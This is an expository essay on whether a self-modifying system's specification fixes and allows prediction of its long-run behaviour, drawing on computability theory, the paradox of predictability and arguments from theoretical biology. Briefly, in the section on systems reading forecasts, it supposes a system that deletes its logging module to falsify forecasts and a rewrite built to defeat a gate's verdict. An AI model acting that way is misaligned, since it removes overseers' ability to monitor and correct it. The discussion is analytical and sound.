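# Predicting the long-run behaviour of self-modifying systems from their specification

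## What it means for a specification to settle the future

A self-modifying system changes its own program, or produces the program that replaces it, as it runs. Some malware rewrites its own instructions during execution, so the code that a scanner finds on disk differs from the code that does the damage. Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud (2009), in *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs*, start from that case and ask whether the disguised text or the hidden one gives the meaning of the program. In artificial intelligence, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes the ability to inspect, modify and redeploy one's own source code as a central feature people ascribe to a future general-purpose AI.

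Philosophers have long asked whether a complete description of a self-modifying system is enough to predict its future. The question is more precise in computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot calculate. It can be understood in more than one way, and the answer depends on which is meant.

### Specifications and traces

A system's specification is its starting program and data, together with the rules for running them. The rules are included because the same string of characters can be a working program in one language and gibberish in another. A system is closed if it receives no input or randomness beyond what its specification contains, and open otherwise. For example, a chess program that plays against itself from a stored opening is closed, while one that plays against a human is open.

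A successor is the version of a system that exists after a rewrite, or a new system that the old one builds. The trace is the sequence of versions the system passes through, each the product of the one before. Let x(0) stand for the starting program with its data, and let F stand for the operation "run this version until it yields its replacement". For a closed system, the whole trace then comes from one short equation:

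x(t+1) = F(x(t))

Here t counts rewrites, not seconds. F is computable, meaning that a mechanical procedure, running the current version, produces the next. Every program is a finite text, so we can number all programs and treat F as a function from numbers to numbers, as Gumbau Mezquita does. If a version gets stuck in a loop and never produces a successor, F has no value at that version and the trace ends there. A version that leaves itself unchanged gives F(x) = x, and the trace repeats it forever.

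The equation also covers the interesting case, in which the system changes the method by which it makes changes. That method belongs to the program, so it is included in x and changes along with the rest of x. F only runs the program, and F itself stays the same however much the versions change.

### Why rewriting adds no computing power

The same observation leads to a stronger claim: whatever a self-modifying program can compute, some program that never changes can compute too. The argument relies on interpreters. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) defines self-interpretation as the ability of a programming formalism to support a universal program, one that takes a finite description of any program in that formalism and applies it to an input. Given such an interpreter, the construction goes like this:

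1. Store the text of the self-modifying program in memory, as data, with a marker at the next instruction.
2. Have the interpreter read that instruction and carry it out.
3. If the instruction is "overwrite line 40", the interpreter overwrites line 40 of the stored text.
4. Return to step 2, reading from the text as it now stands.

The interpreter's own code never changes, but its memory goes through the same versions as the original system would have. The converse is trivial, since a program that can rewrite itself need not do so. Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud gave a constructive version of the result, a procedure for turning a self-modifying program into an equivalent one that does not modify itself.

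*Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) shows how to translate a self-modifying pushdown system into an ordinary one with fixed rules. A pushdown system is a machine with finitely many control states and a stack for memory. In the self-modifying kind, certain moves swap one of the machine's rules for another. The fixed machine uses the pair (p, θ) as its control state, where p is the original machine's control state and θ is the set of rules now in force. Applying an ordinary rule leaves θ unchanged, while swapping a rule changes θ but not the stack. The fixed machine has a corresponding move in both cases. It can be much larger than the original, because n available rules allow up to 2^n different rule sets, and it may need separate control states for all of them.

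The fixed machine needs somewhere to store the current program. Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, studied Ianov schemata, a minimal kind of flowchart, and found that an ordinary schema can match a self-modifying one, but that certain programs that grow fall outside the class. A general-purpose computer with unlimited memory does not have this limit. Rewriting alone is also enough for general computation. Morse (2018), in *Pure Infinitely Self-Modifying Code is Realizable and Turing-complete*, described code in which every instruction only modifies other instructions, yet which can compute anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can.

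Ordinary programs can inspect their own text, just as they can modify themselves, without any special mechanism. This follows from a classical result, the recursion theorem. For any procedure p that takes a program text and an input, there is a procedure p′ that behaves on every input as p would if given the text of p′ and that input.

A self-modifying program can be described as data in the memory of a fixed interpreter, so the line between program and data is a matter of convention. "The system never deletes its shutdown routine" can be read as a claim about a changing program or about the contents of the interpreter's memory. Self-modification as such therefore cannot be the reason a system's future is hard to predict, because a program that never rewrites itself poses the same problem. A human analyst may still find the self-modifying version much harder to read.

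### Three questions about the long run

A long-run property is a claim about the whole unbounded trace, such as "it never does X" or "it eventually does Y". There are three separate things to ask about one:

- Does the specification determine it?
- Can an outside observer calculate it?
- Can the system itself, or another predictor in the same world, calculate it?

The specification of a closed system determines its future, almost by definition. The equation gives x(1) from x(0), then x(2) from x(1), with no choice at any step. "Determined" means fixed by the specification, whether or not anyone can calculate the result. Whether the trace contains a version that does X is therefore already settled, even if no one will ever find out.

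Whether a specification settles the future is a separate question from whether anyone can calculate that future. An outside observer has the full specification, as much time and paper as the calculation takes, and no way of influencing the system. An embedded predictor is part of the same world as the system it predicts, so it has to share that world's time and memory, and its forecast may reach the system and change what the system does next. The extreme case is a system that tries to forecast its own behaviour. An argument that works against an embedded predictor may therefore not apply to an outside observer, and an argument against either one doesn't show that the future is open.

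If an input i(t) arrives before each rewrite, the equation becomes x(t+1) = F(x(t), i(t)), and the specification gives one trace for each possible sequence of inputs instead of a single trace. A claim that the system never does X must then state whether it holds for all inputs or only for inputs within certain bounds. If a specification of the system's surroundings is available, adding it makes the system closed again.

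If a system flips coins, its specification gives a probability distribution over traces, and a long-run property has a probability instead of a truth value. Suppose a program flips a fair coin at each rewrite and stops at the first heads. The chance that it is still running after t rewrites is 1/2^t, so it stops with probability 1, although it would never stop on the trace where every flip is tails. If the software instead uses a pseudorandom number generator (a formula whose output only looks random) and the specification includes the seed, the system is closed and the trace is fixed.

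### Behaviour with a date and behaviour without one

Simulation answers questions that have a date in them. To learn what a closed system will be doing after a million machine steps, run a copy for a million machine steps. That can be expensive, and a copy that is no faster than the original will not give the answer early, but the procedure always finishes. (The count has to be in machine steps. A count in rewrites won't do, because a stuck version might never reach the next rewrite.)

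When a claim about the system has no date attached, simulation may be able to settle it in only one direction. If the system *eventually* does Y, a long enough run will confirm it, but if it doesn't, the run just continues and the observer never learns that Y isn't coming. A run can therefore refute the claim that the system never does Y, but can't confirm it merely by continuing. For some claims, such as "it does Y infinitely often", a run may settle nothing in either direction, because any finite stretch of the trace is consistent with both answers.

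A very small self-modifying program shows the difference. Its text contains a whole number, and each rewrite halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. The rest of the text stays the same. If the first version holds 27, the next ones hold 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, 94 and so on. The number climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 rewrites, after which the program cycles through 4, 2 and 1 forever. Anyone can check this by simulation in a fraction of a second.

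The Collatz conjecture, which dates from 1937, is that the program reaches 1 from *every* positive starting number. Computers have checked all starts up to 2^71, about 2.36 × 10^21, without finding an exception. There is also a heuristic reason to believe it. Each odd number in a sequence is on average about three quarters of the previous odd one, so sequences should shrink. But this reasoning treats the steps as independent coin flips, which they are not.

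The conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when *Up or down at every integer* (Vasilyev, 2026) treated it as open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) includes that month's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in its selected list of AI-assisted results, but no proof of the conjecture. Lech Mazur's September 2026 manuscript on ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematical problems, falls well short of covering every starting number n, but it proves that a positive fraction of them reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. The number 27 is not among them, because it takes more than the roughly 34 steps the bound would allow.

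Neither length nor any obvious kind of complexity makes the rule hard to predict. Vasilyev combines the tripling step with the halving that always follows it, so that odd x goes up to (3x+1)/2 and even x goes down to x/2, and then alters the rule at selected numbers. In one variant, odd numbers that leave remainder 9 or 15 on division by 16 go down to (x+1)/2 instead of up. This changes the rule for one integer in eight, and every start then provably reaches the cycle between 1 and 2. In another variant, the odd numbers follow the original rule, but a very thin set of even numbers, beginning 2, 8, 12, 18, 62, goes up to 3x/2. The sequence from 1 then runs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 27, 41 and provably grows forever. The specification determines the long run equally well in all three systems, but only the two altered systems have a proof of what the long run is.

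### Halting, decidability and proof

The best-known question about the long run is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which is called the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable. A class of questions is undecidable if no single procedure halts with the right answer to every question in it.

Undecidability is a property of classes of questions, though people often misapply it to single questions. The Collatz conjecture has a yes-or-no answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, although nobody knows which. Undecidability arises when the rule varies from question to question. Vasilyev notes that questions about generalized Collatz maps, where the arithmetic can differ from one remainder class to another, are undecidable in general. This doesn't settle whether a proof exists for any particular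 map.

Many of the questions people most want to ask about programs concern semantic properties, which are properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. Gumbau Mezquita gives "has at most 100 states" as an example of a property of the description, which can be checked by counting. "Sorts every list correctly" is a semantic property, and two programs can both have it without sharing a line of code. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, point out that the classical theorems about semantic properties concern the function a program computes, not how it computes that function, for instance how quickly.

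A proof can sometimes establish that a program will never do something, where simulation cannot. For example, a program that starts with the number 2 and adds 2 at every rewrite will never hold an odd number, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. This argument covers infinitely many versions of the program. A formal proof writes out such an argument in full as a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so that a machine can check it. Lean, the proof checker behind many recent results, checks proofs with what Liu calls a small trusted kernel, the part of the software that accepts or rejects each proof.

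A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen without soundness. Paulson (2026) recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Ramana Kumar produced a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that both Lean and a separate checker, Nanoda, accepted. The disproof was wrong and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the release note for the repair (Lean, 2026), the bug let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", or of any other theorem, and Kumar used a different bug to get past Nanoda. The same trick would also have "proved" the conjecture.

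Soundness implies consistency, since two contradictory statements cannot both be true, but a system can be consistent without being sound. Suppose a program runs forever, but some consistent system for reasoning about arithmetic cannot prove that it does. Adding the axiom "this program eventually stops" cannot produce a contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof, in the old system, that the program runs forever. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, even though its new axiom is false.

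## Philosophical arguments about prediction in a deterministic world

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one moment. He wrote that if this intellect could also do the calculations, "nothing would be uncertain" to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. He assumed determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix its state at every later time. A closed self-modifying system is a small deterministic world whose specification supplies both the laws and the initial state.

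Laplace's intellect faces a difficulty if it is part of the world it is forecasting. Suppose a box with a red light and a green light receives a forecast of which light it will show, and then shows the other one. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls such a box a counterpredictive device and points out that it is easy to build, since any machine that can compute a two-valued function can be set up this way. If the intellect has to reveal its forecast to the box, the forecast will be wrong, even though the laws and the state of the world fix which light comes on. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

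### From Popper to Landsberg and Evans

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that classical physics, like quantum mechanics, limits what a predictor inside the world can forecast. One of his reasons was that a physical predictor cannot hold a complete and current description of itself. He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot answer some arithmetical questions, including whether it is itself consistent. Popper inferred that a computer cannot predict whether it will be able to answer such a question about the information it will hold later. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that a better predictor could respond to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to forecast.

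From 1960 on, Donald MacKay asked what would follow if the human brain were as mechanical as a clock. A computer could then forecast a person's choice from the state of the brain, and the forecast might well be right as long as the person didn't see it. But believing the forecast would change the person's brain, so the forecast would describe a brain state that no longer existed. MacKay concluded that the choice was "logically indeterminate" until the person made it. Rummens and Cuypers object that he relied on a very odd notion of truth, in which a forecast is true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard and believed it.

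MacKay's argument has a simpler gap, because a changed brain can still make the same choice. People who are told that they will eat breakfast tomorrow usually do. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács adapts the argument to a man called Peter, who computes his own decision and reads it off a monitor. The laws L and his brain state S imply the decision P. Reading P puts his brain in a new state S′, and Takács concludes that he will then make a different decision, P′, but the premises don't guarantee that P′ differs from P.

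In 1965 Michael Scriven added to the argument a person determined to defy the forecast. The predictor doesn't have to reveal the forecast, because the person has the same information and ability to calculate, and so can repeat the predictor's calculation and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the two may not both be able to finish their calculations. Each has to work through the other's calculation, so extra time for either means more work for the other, and Scriven had not shown that any amount of time would be enough for both. In 1970 P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans pointed out that the person was unnecessary, because a computer could be programmed to output 1 when fed 0 and 0 when fed 1.

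### A forecast that nobody can deliver

Rummens and Cuypers strip the puzzle down to a few lines. They allow the predictor perfect information and unlimited computing power.

1. At time t0, someone asks the predictor what another system will do at a later time t2. The action A will be either 0 or 1.
2. At time t1, between the two, the predictor must write down its forecast P, also 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if P = A.
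3. The other system reads P.
4. That system always does the opposite of what it reads, so A = not-P.
5. The predictor therefore needs a P for which P = not-P, and there isn't one.

The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor arrived at P, so better data would not help. The action can still be certain. Suppose the predictor writes 0 by default whenever it can't find a solution. It will then write 0, and the other system will do 1. Anyone who knows the arrangement can work this out, including the predictor. But if the predictor wrote 1 instead, the system would read 1 and do 0.

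In the default case, the available information implies that A = 1, but the predictor cannot announce this because an announcement is a physical event with its own effects. Scriven was therefore mistaken to conclude that the information implies either a false forecast or none at all.

Rummens and Cuypers accordingly separate two kinds of predictability. A universe has external predictability if an observer outside it, knowing its initial state and laws, could predict everything in it. It has embedded predictability if some system inside it could do so. Determinism guarantees external predictability but not embedded predictability. Let U0 be the initial state of the universe. The laws fix both the embedded predictor's forecast, P = g(U0), and the action it is trying to predict, A = h(U0). They do not fix an outside observer's forecast, P\*, so the observer is free to set P\* = A. The embedded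 predictor is right only if P = A, which may hold, but nothing guarantees it because both values are already fixed. In the default case, g(U0) = 0 and h(U0) = 1, so the embedded forecast is wrong.

The box cannot do the opposite of what the outside observer predicts. Its action A would have to equal not-P\*, where P\* is the observer's prediction. Since P\* = A, this would mean A = not-A, which is a contradiction.

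The definition of embedded predictability is demanding, because a single unpredictable event is enough for it to fail. Much ordinary forecasting is still possible when it does. Astronomers are part of the universe, and their calculations have a minute gravitational effect on Jupiter, but they can ignore that effect when they predict Jupiter's orbit.

### What goes wrong?

One common reply is that a fast enough predictor would succeed. It could form a secret forecast, work out how the box would respond, and keep revising the forecast until it was ahead of the box. Rummens and Cuypers consider three cases. If both machines have finite speed, the result depends on the hardware, and a sufficiently fast box defeats any given predictor. If both are infinitely fast, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 without settling. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it succeeds, but only by waiting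 until the box has no time left to react, which hardly counts as prediction. Requiring the forecast by a fixed time t1 rules out all three cases. It also answers Lewis and Richardson for the announced version, because a box that reads the forecast can flip one digit without repeating any calculation.

Ismael argues instead that nothing inside a universe could ever know what Laplace's intellect knows. In Newton's physics, whatever past events a predictor has listed, there could be another body, not on the list, whose pull changes what happens next. To derive the future, the predictor must also know that the list is complete, which no amount of observation can establish. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so if the box acts one second after the forecast, events up to 300,000 kilometres away can affect it even though no signal from them could have reached the predictor in time.

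Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor doesn't need to *know* that its list is complete, because it could guess correctly. The box would still defeat the forecast, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure. Dorst also describes a universe with labelled edges that is like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An inhabitant could tour the whole grid and work out its total state.

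I find no way around this objection for software in particular.

A specification is complete by definition, so nobody has to guess whether something is missing from it. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) gives a fourteen-line program that asks the user to forecast whether its output will be true or false, then prints the opposite. The user can read every line and still can't enter a correct forecast. A second part of Ismael's explanation does apply to this case. Any calculation of the output from past events has to include the forecast, so the user would first have to predict their own forecast.

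Dorst's own explanation relies on the Humean view that laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens and do not make anything happen. That includes the forecast and the box's response. If a predictor has the state of the world right and calculates correctly, but its forecast still fails, it must have been wrong about the laws. A Humean can explain this error, because the forecast itself helped to settle what the laws are. Dorst compares this to guessing which melody someone is playing on a piano when the only way to answer is to press a key on the same piano. Dorst accepts that the explanation works only if facts about the future do not exist yet, a view of time that seems to conflict with relativity.

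The default case counts against this, because the predictor there is right about the laws and the state, and right that A = 1, but still writes 0. One of Dorst's own examples has the same weakness. Avi guesses the laws and a past state of the universe. Her colleague Trey uses her guess to calculate what a counterpredictive device will do, then feeds the result into the device. Dorst concludes that Avi's guess must be wrong, but the error could be in Trey's calculation instead. If her guess is right, a correct calculation has to include what Trey will feed into the device, and any answer he could feed in would be false. In Syrakos's program, too, the rules of the programming language are fixed before anyone runs it, and they don't summarise what it goes on to do.

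Victor Gijsbers, in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2023), traces the problem to Turing's proof about halting. As Takács reports the argument, even a predictor outside the universe can fail, because a system that can run the same procedure can calculate the forecast and do the opposite. Takács goes further and concludes that no deterministic system can be predicted, which does not follow from a result about programs as a class.

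Syrakos objects that the halting problem concerns an unlimited future, whereas the box acts at a known time. Suppose a system must act by its thousandth step. An outside predictor can simulate all thousand steps and see the action. To defy that predictor by copying its method, the system would have to finish simulating its own thousand steps early enough to react before the thousandth, and it would run out of steps first. Gijsbers's argument therefore does not rule out an outside predictor that can take longer than the system, provided the question is about what happens by a specified time. Turing's result still applies to questions with no time limit.

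Syrakos thinks the paradox shows nothing about determinism, and illustrates this with a row of five dominoes and a heavy block. In one slot the block props up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. The predictor has to signal "it will fall" by putting the block in the slot that props the domino up, and "it will stand" by putting it in the other. Described without mentioning prediction, the task is to make a propped-up domino fall or keep an unsupported one standing after its neighbour hits it, and both are physically impossible.

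He then puts a computer in a sealed room with the dominoes and has it simulate the whole room, itself included. The simulation reaches the moment when the computer's mechanical arm will move the block, but where the arm puts it depends on the final forecast, which the computer hasn't calculated yet. If the computer provisionally assumes that the domino falls, the simulation ends with it standing, and vice versa, so repeating the calculation alternates between the two.

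Syrakos is right that none of this undermines determinism, and Rummens and Cuypers agree. But the practical limit still applies to anyone who has to give a forecast to the system the forecast is about.

He also argues that a computer cannot predict itself even when nothing acts to falsify the prediction. Suppose that at every time t the computer's memory represents its own state at time 2t. The state at 2t represents the state at 4t, which represents the state at 8t, and so on, so a finite memory would have to represent infinitely many future states. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because the present state of any closed deterministic system already fixes infinitely many later ones. The difficulty is extracting them quickly enough. The argument does make it implausible that a busy computer could keep a complete running forecast of itself, but it doesn't rule out modest self-predictions.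 For example, a program that counts to 1,000 and stops can contain a correct prediction that it will stop at 1,000.

### Forecasts that come true when published

The general problem is to solve P = f(P), where f(P) is the system's action after it reads the forecast P. A solution, called a fixed point of f, is a forecast that remains correct after the system has read it. With two possible actions, there are only four possible functions f.

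| Reaction | Action after reading 0 | Action after reading 1 | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always does 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conforms | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Defies | 1 | 0 | None |

Rummens and Cuypers expect such equations generally to have no solution, and describe the conforming system, which they call fatalist, as an exception. Counting the possible reaction rules suggests instead that most allow at least one correct announcement. With two possible actions, three of the four rules have a fixed point. With n actions, (n−1)^n of the n^n rules have none, a share that rises towards about 37 per cent as n grows. The count gives every rule equal weight, however, and does not show which ones real people or programs follow.

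In 1954, Herbert Simon showed for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for social events more generally, that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. They assumed that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome.

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's share of the vote, and some supporters stay at home if victory looks safe. Let the actual share be 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.8 produces a result of 0.4, and a forecast of 0.4 produces 0.6, so both are wrong. The forecast is correct only if p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533.

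If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast and always stays between 0 and 1, some forecast equals the outcome it produces. The outcome is at least as high as a forecast of 0 and at most as high as a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the corresponding result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

Trial and error may not find the correct forecast even when one exists. In the example above, publishing each result as the next forecast works because the error halves each time. But if the outcome were 1 − p, the correct forecast would be 0.5, and a pollster who started at 0.8 would get 0.2, then 0.8 again, and so on forever. That pollster would have to know how the outcome depends on the forecast and solve p = 1 − p.

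When people have a yes-or-no reaction to a forecast, there may be no forecast that comes true once it is published. Suppose voters see only a headline, and the candidate gets 40 per cent of the vote after "will win" and 60 per cent after "will lose". Whichever headline is published will be false. Choosing the headline by tossing a coin doesn't help, since the voters react to the one that appears.

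There can also be more than one fixed point. A conforming system makes either announcement come true, so the predictor in effect chooses the outcome. Ismael treats a person's decisions as self-fulfilling forecasts of this kind.

### A system that reads forecasts before it rewrites itself

The same reasoning applies to a self-modifying system that reads a forecast p(t) before each rewrite, so that x(t+1) = F(x(t), p(t)). Suppose it deletes its logging module if the forecast says that the successor will keep the module, and keeps it if the forecast says that the successor will delete it. No forecast of either kind will be correct if the system reads it first. (A candidate rewrite can be built to do the opposite of a gate's verdict in much the same way.)

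Most systems that read forecasts need not defy every one. Rummens and Cuypers describe mechanisms that reject a forecast only under certain conditions, for instance when the forecaster is trying to manipulate them. Even if a system always defies forecasts of its choice, the forecaster can correctly describe its rule by saying, "If you read 'keep' you will delete, and if you read 'delete' you will keep." That description is correct whatever the system goes on to do. The forecaster can also make a weaker prediction that holds for either choice. If neither of the two possible successors can open a network connection, the forecaster can announce that the next version won't open one, and the system can't falsify that by switching between them.

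A forecast made outside the system and kept secret from it avoids the problem. An analyst copies the specification, runs the copy on another machine and writes down what the successor will be. The original never reads the result, so its reaction to forecasts doesn't matter. The analyst is still part of the same universe, and so is strictly an embedded predictor. Popper wrote that complete separation would take a "one-way membrane", through which information about the system could reach the predictor but nothing could pass back. Rummens and Cuypers note that no physical barrier is perfect, since gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range. For a digital computer a good barrier is usually enough, because a disturbance too weak to flip a bit leaves the computation unchanged.

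If a system could make a forecast false by reading it, the forecast must stay hidden from the system until the period it covers has ended. A forecast about the tenth rewrite must therefore stay hidden until that rewrite, while a forecast that the system will never do X must stay hidden permanently.

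## Philosophical arguments about whether a design settles the long run

Some theorists of living systems claim that a system that keeps building new parts for itself has no complete specification, however much its designers write down. This is more radical than anything in the dispute over counterpredictive devices, where nobody doubts that the device has a complete description. If these theorists are right, the equation x(t+1) = F(x(t)) describes only a simplified model of such a system, which may leave out whatever matters most in the long run.

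### Component-systems

George Kampis, a Hungarian theorist of biology and cognition, made this claim in his 1991 book *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science*. He applied it to what he named component-systems. Goertzel (1994), in *Self-Generating Systems*, quotes the definition, which has three conditions:

1. There is a finite set of permanent building blocks that cannot be divided.
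2. The blocks combine into an open-ended variety of components, according to some composition rule.
3. The system's own processes assemble components and take them apart, in such a way that every component the rule allows can actually come about.

Kampis suggested imagining LEGO structures that can each act on other structures and turn them into new ones. His main biological example was a soup of organic molecules.

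In his "Main Theorem", Kampis states that nobody can know the names of the components, or what the names mean, before the system produces them. In an ordinary scientific model, the names stay the same and only the values change. A weather model, for instance, tracks temperature and pressure throughout. A component-system also produces new observables, meaning new properties to measure, just as wingspan became measurable only once something had wings. He concluded that the behaviour of such systems is "fully uncomputable and unpredictable".

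Joslyn (1996), in a review of *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science*, reports two answers that Kampis gave to the objection that all possible components could be listed in advance, since they are made from the same blocks. On that view, creating a component would just mean filling in an entry in a universal library. Kampis answered first that describing a component takes about as much information as building it, so a model saves no work and the observer has to let the system run. Second, he argued that no list of the components' properties would be complete, because every combination of parts has unplanned side effects.

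A system that has to be played out can still be computable. "Uncomputable" means that no procedure gives the answer, however long it runs, and playing the system out is a procedure. Joslyn admired the book, but thought that Kampis should have granted that the library was possible in principle and argued instead that it was useless in practice. That seems right, since a library of every possible genome only 1,000 letters long would have 4^1000 entries, or about 10^602. Joslyn also points out that a complex system will always do the same thing, even if nobody can say what that is until they have seen it once.

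Goertzel complains that Kampis never gives an adequate formal definition, which makes the theorem hard to attack or defend. His reason was that if components transform other components, then a component is a function that can take itself as input, which ordinary set theory forbids. But two hundred pages later, Kampis cites Löfgren's 1968 proof that the ordinary axioms leave open whether such functions exist. The difficulty doesn't arise for software, because programs act on texts, and a program can take its own text as input.

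Goertzel then describes a LEGO universe that a computer can run. He numbers all the possible structures and treats each number as a program that turns numbers into other numbers, so every structure can act on every other. He concedes that this version fails the third condition, because fixed rules will produce only some of the structures. He therefore lets the machine make random errors, which gives every structure some chance of appearing, however small. A computer that can make random choices can simulate this universe.

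Goertzel concedes more here than he needs to. Suppose one component is a builder that makes every LEGO structure in order of size, starting with single bricks. There are finitely many structures of each size, so the builder eventually makes every one. All three conditions then hold without any randomness. The theorem could still be true of a system whose composition rule allows a set of components that no procedure can list. But the uncomputability would then come from the rule itself, not from the production of new things.

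Random error explains why a real component-system might look as if it had no specification. Goertzel imagines a robot that rebuilds itself and sometimes makes slight mistakes. The mistakes add up, and after fifty years no one can say what the robot will have become. But a specification that includes the error rates still gives a probability for each possible trace, as the specification of any randomized program does.

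### Something has to stay fixed

Kampis, in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment*, later distinguished partial from complete self-modification. A LISP program that edits its own text modifies itself only partially, because its interpreter never changes. A more elaborate program might also rewrite its interpreter, and then the operating system, but the chip would still carry out instructions as its makers intended. Kampis writes that some level has to stay fixed or "the whole building collapses into nonsense". A completely self-modifying system would have no fixed level, and he concludes that it would not be defined at all.

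Kampis concedes most of what matters for software, because he accepts the slogan that anything people can define, they can simulate. By his own account, any system with a specification is only partially self-modifying, and its fixed level is the F of the equation. If completely self-modifying systems exist, they are natural objects and not programs.

A robot that rebuilds its own chips is a harder case, because the fixed level has to be physics. Goertzel relies on David Deutsch's 1985 result that a quantum computer can simulate any system that quantum physics describes, to any desired accuracy. An ordinary computer can also compute every function that a quantum computer can. So a component-system that was uncomputable in the strong sense would have to break the known laws of physics.

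Kampis also discusses Nomic, a game by Peter Suber in which every move is a proposal to change one of the rules. The players vote on each proposal, and they can change the voting rules too. They could turn Nomic into Monopoly by adding rules for the board and dice and then repealing everything else. The 29 starting rules don't determine what the game will be after a hundred moves, because the players' votes come from outside the rules, which makes Nomic an open system. But if programs with known code cast the votes, and the specification includes that code, the starting position determines every later rule.

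### Possibilities that nobody can list in advance

Kampis's point about side effects has a more developed relative in theoretical biology. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere*, argue that no law of the kind found in physics determines how life evolves. Their argument depends on the phase space, which is the set of all the states a system could be in, described by whichever quantities matter to the theory. It runs roughly as follows:

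1. A physicist chooses the phase space first, then writes equations of motion in it, adds the boundary conditions and derives what the system will do.
2. In evolution, the quantities that matter are biological functions, such as pumping blood or hearing.
3. Any part of an organism has an indefinite number of possible uses, and no procedure can list them. Selection reveals which ones matter only after the fact.
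4. Nobody can therefore write down the phase space of evolution in advance, or the equations of motion.
5. Nobody can state the boundary conditions in advance either, because these are the niches that organisms live in, and organisms keep creating new ones.

Their main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a constant depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them and left a sac containing both air and water. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm without causing it. They doubt that anyone could name every such change of use that might happen to humans in the next three million years. They write that we don't know what can happen, let alone what will.

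They anticipate the reply that physicists already handle phase spaces that grow. In statistical mechanics the number of particles can vary at random, and each extra particle adds dimensions to the space. They answer that a new electron has the same properties as all the others, so physicists need only count the particles, whereas hearing, when it evolved, was not another instance of something that already existed.

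Longo and colleagues also stress how little of what is possible the universe ever produces. There are 20^200 (about 10^260) possible proteins 200 amino acids long. They say the universe could not make them all in 10^39 times its present age, even if every particle did nothing else. But this example fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because a few symbols specify the whole set even though it is far too big to explore.

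Longo and colleagues make claims both about what people can describe beforehand and about what is determined. "We do not even know" is about description, but they also call the contexts of life "intrinsically indeterminate". Noema's *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, an interview with Kauffman, introduces his view with the statement that the future is "open and not pre-determined". Longo and colleagues attribute part of the indeterminacy to quantum events, which they think cause some mutations. That may well be true, but it is ordinary physical randomness, and would make evolution unpredictable even if biologists had a complete list of every possible organ.

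A simulation shows that an event can be determined even if nobody listed it as a possibility. Suppose someone runs a computer model of evolving programs with a fixed seed for its random numbers. After a week, one program starts copying itself by using its neighbour's copying routine. Nobody had listed being used by parasites among the things that copying routines do, but the event was determined from the first step. The space of possible states was also easy to state in advance, since a memory of n bits has 2^n possible contents. Only the right description of some of those contents was missing. So nothing follows from the argument about what is determined in a closed self-modifying program.

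Proving a long-run property, such as that a system never does X, requires first defining X. A designer who lists every forbidden use of a network connection may miss one, as a biologist studying lungfish might have failed to foresee the swim bladder. The proof could then be correct while the system still did something terrible. More computing power would not fix this, because the mistake is in the definition of what to prove.

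*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) takes the argument much further, but unsuccessfully. It starts from the fact that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block. In set theory, two sets are equal only if they have the same members, and nobody can prove whether these two collections do. The paper concludes that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce the future of the biosphere. But set theory doesn't require anyone to be able to list a set's members or prove that two sets are equal. Mathematicians routinely reason about the set of programs that run forever, though no procedure can list all of them and nothing else. A better argument would be that "use" is too vague to define a set. A published referee report on another of Kauffman's papers, *The World Is Not a Theorem*, also resists the general conclusion. The referee attributes the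 problem to purely symbolic mathematics that leaves out meaning, rather than to deduction itself.

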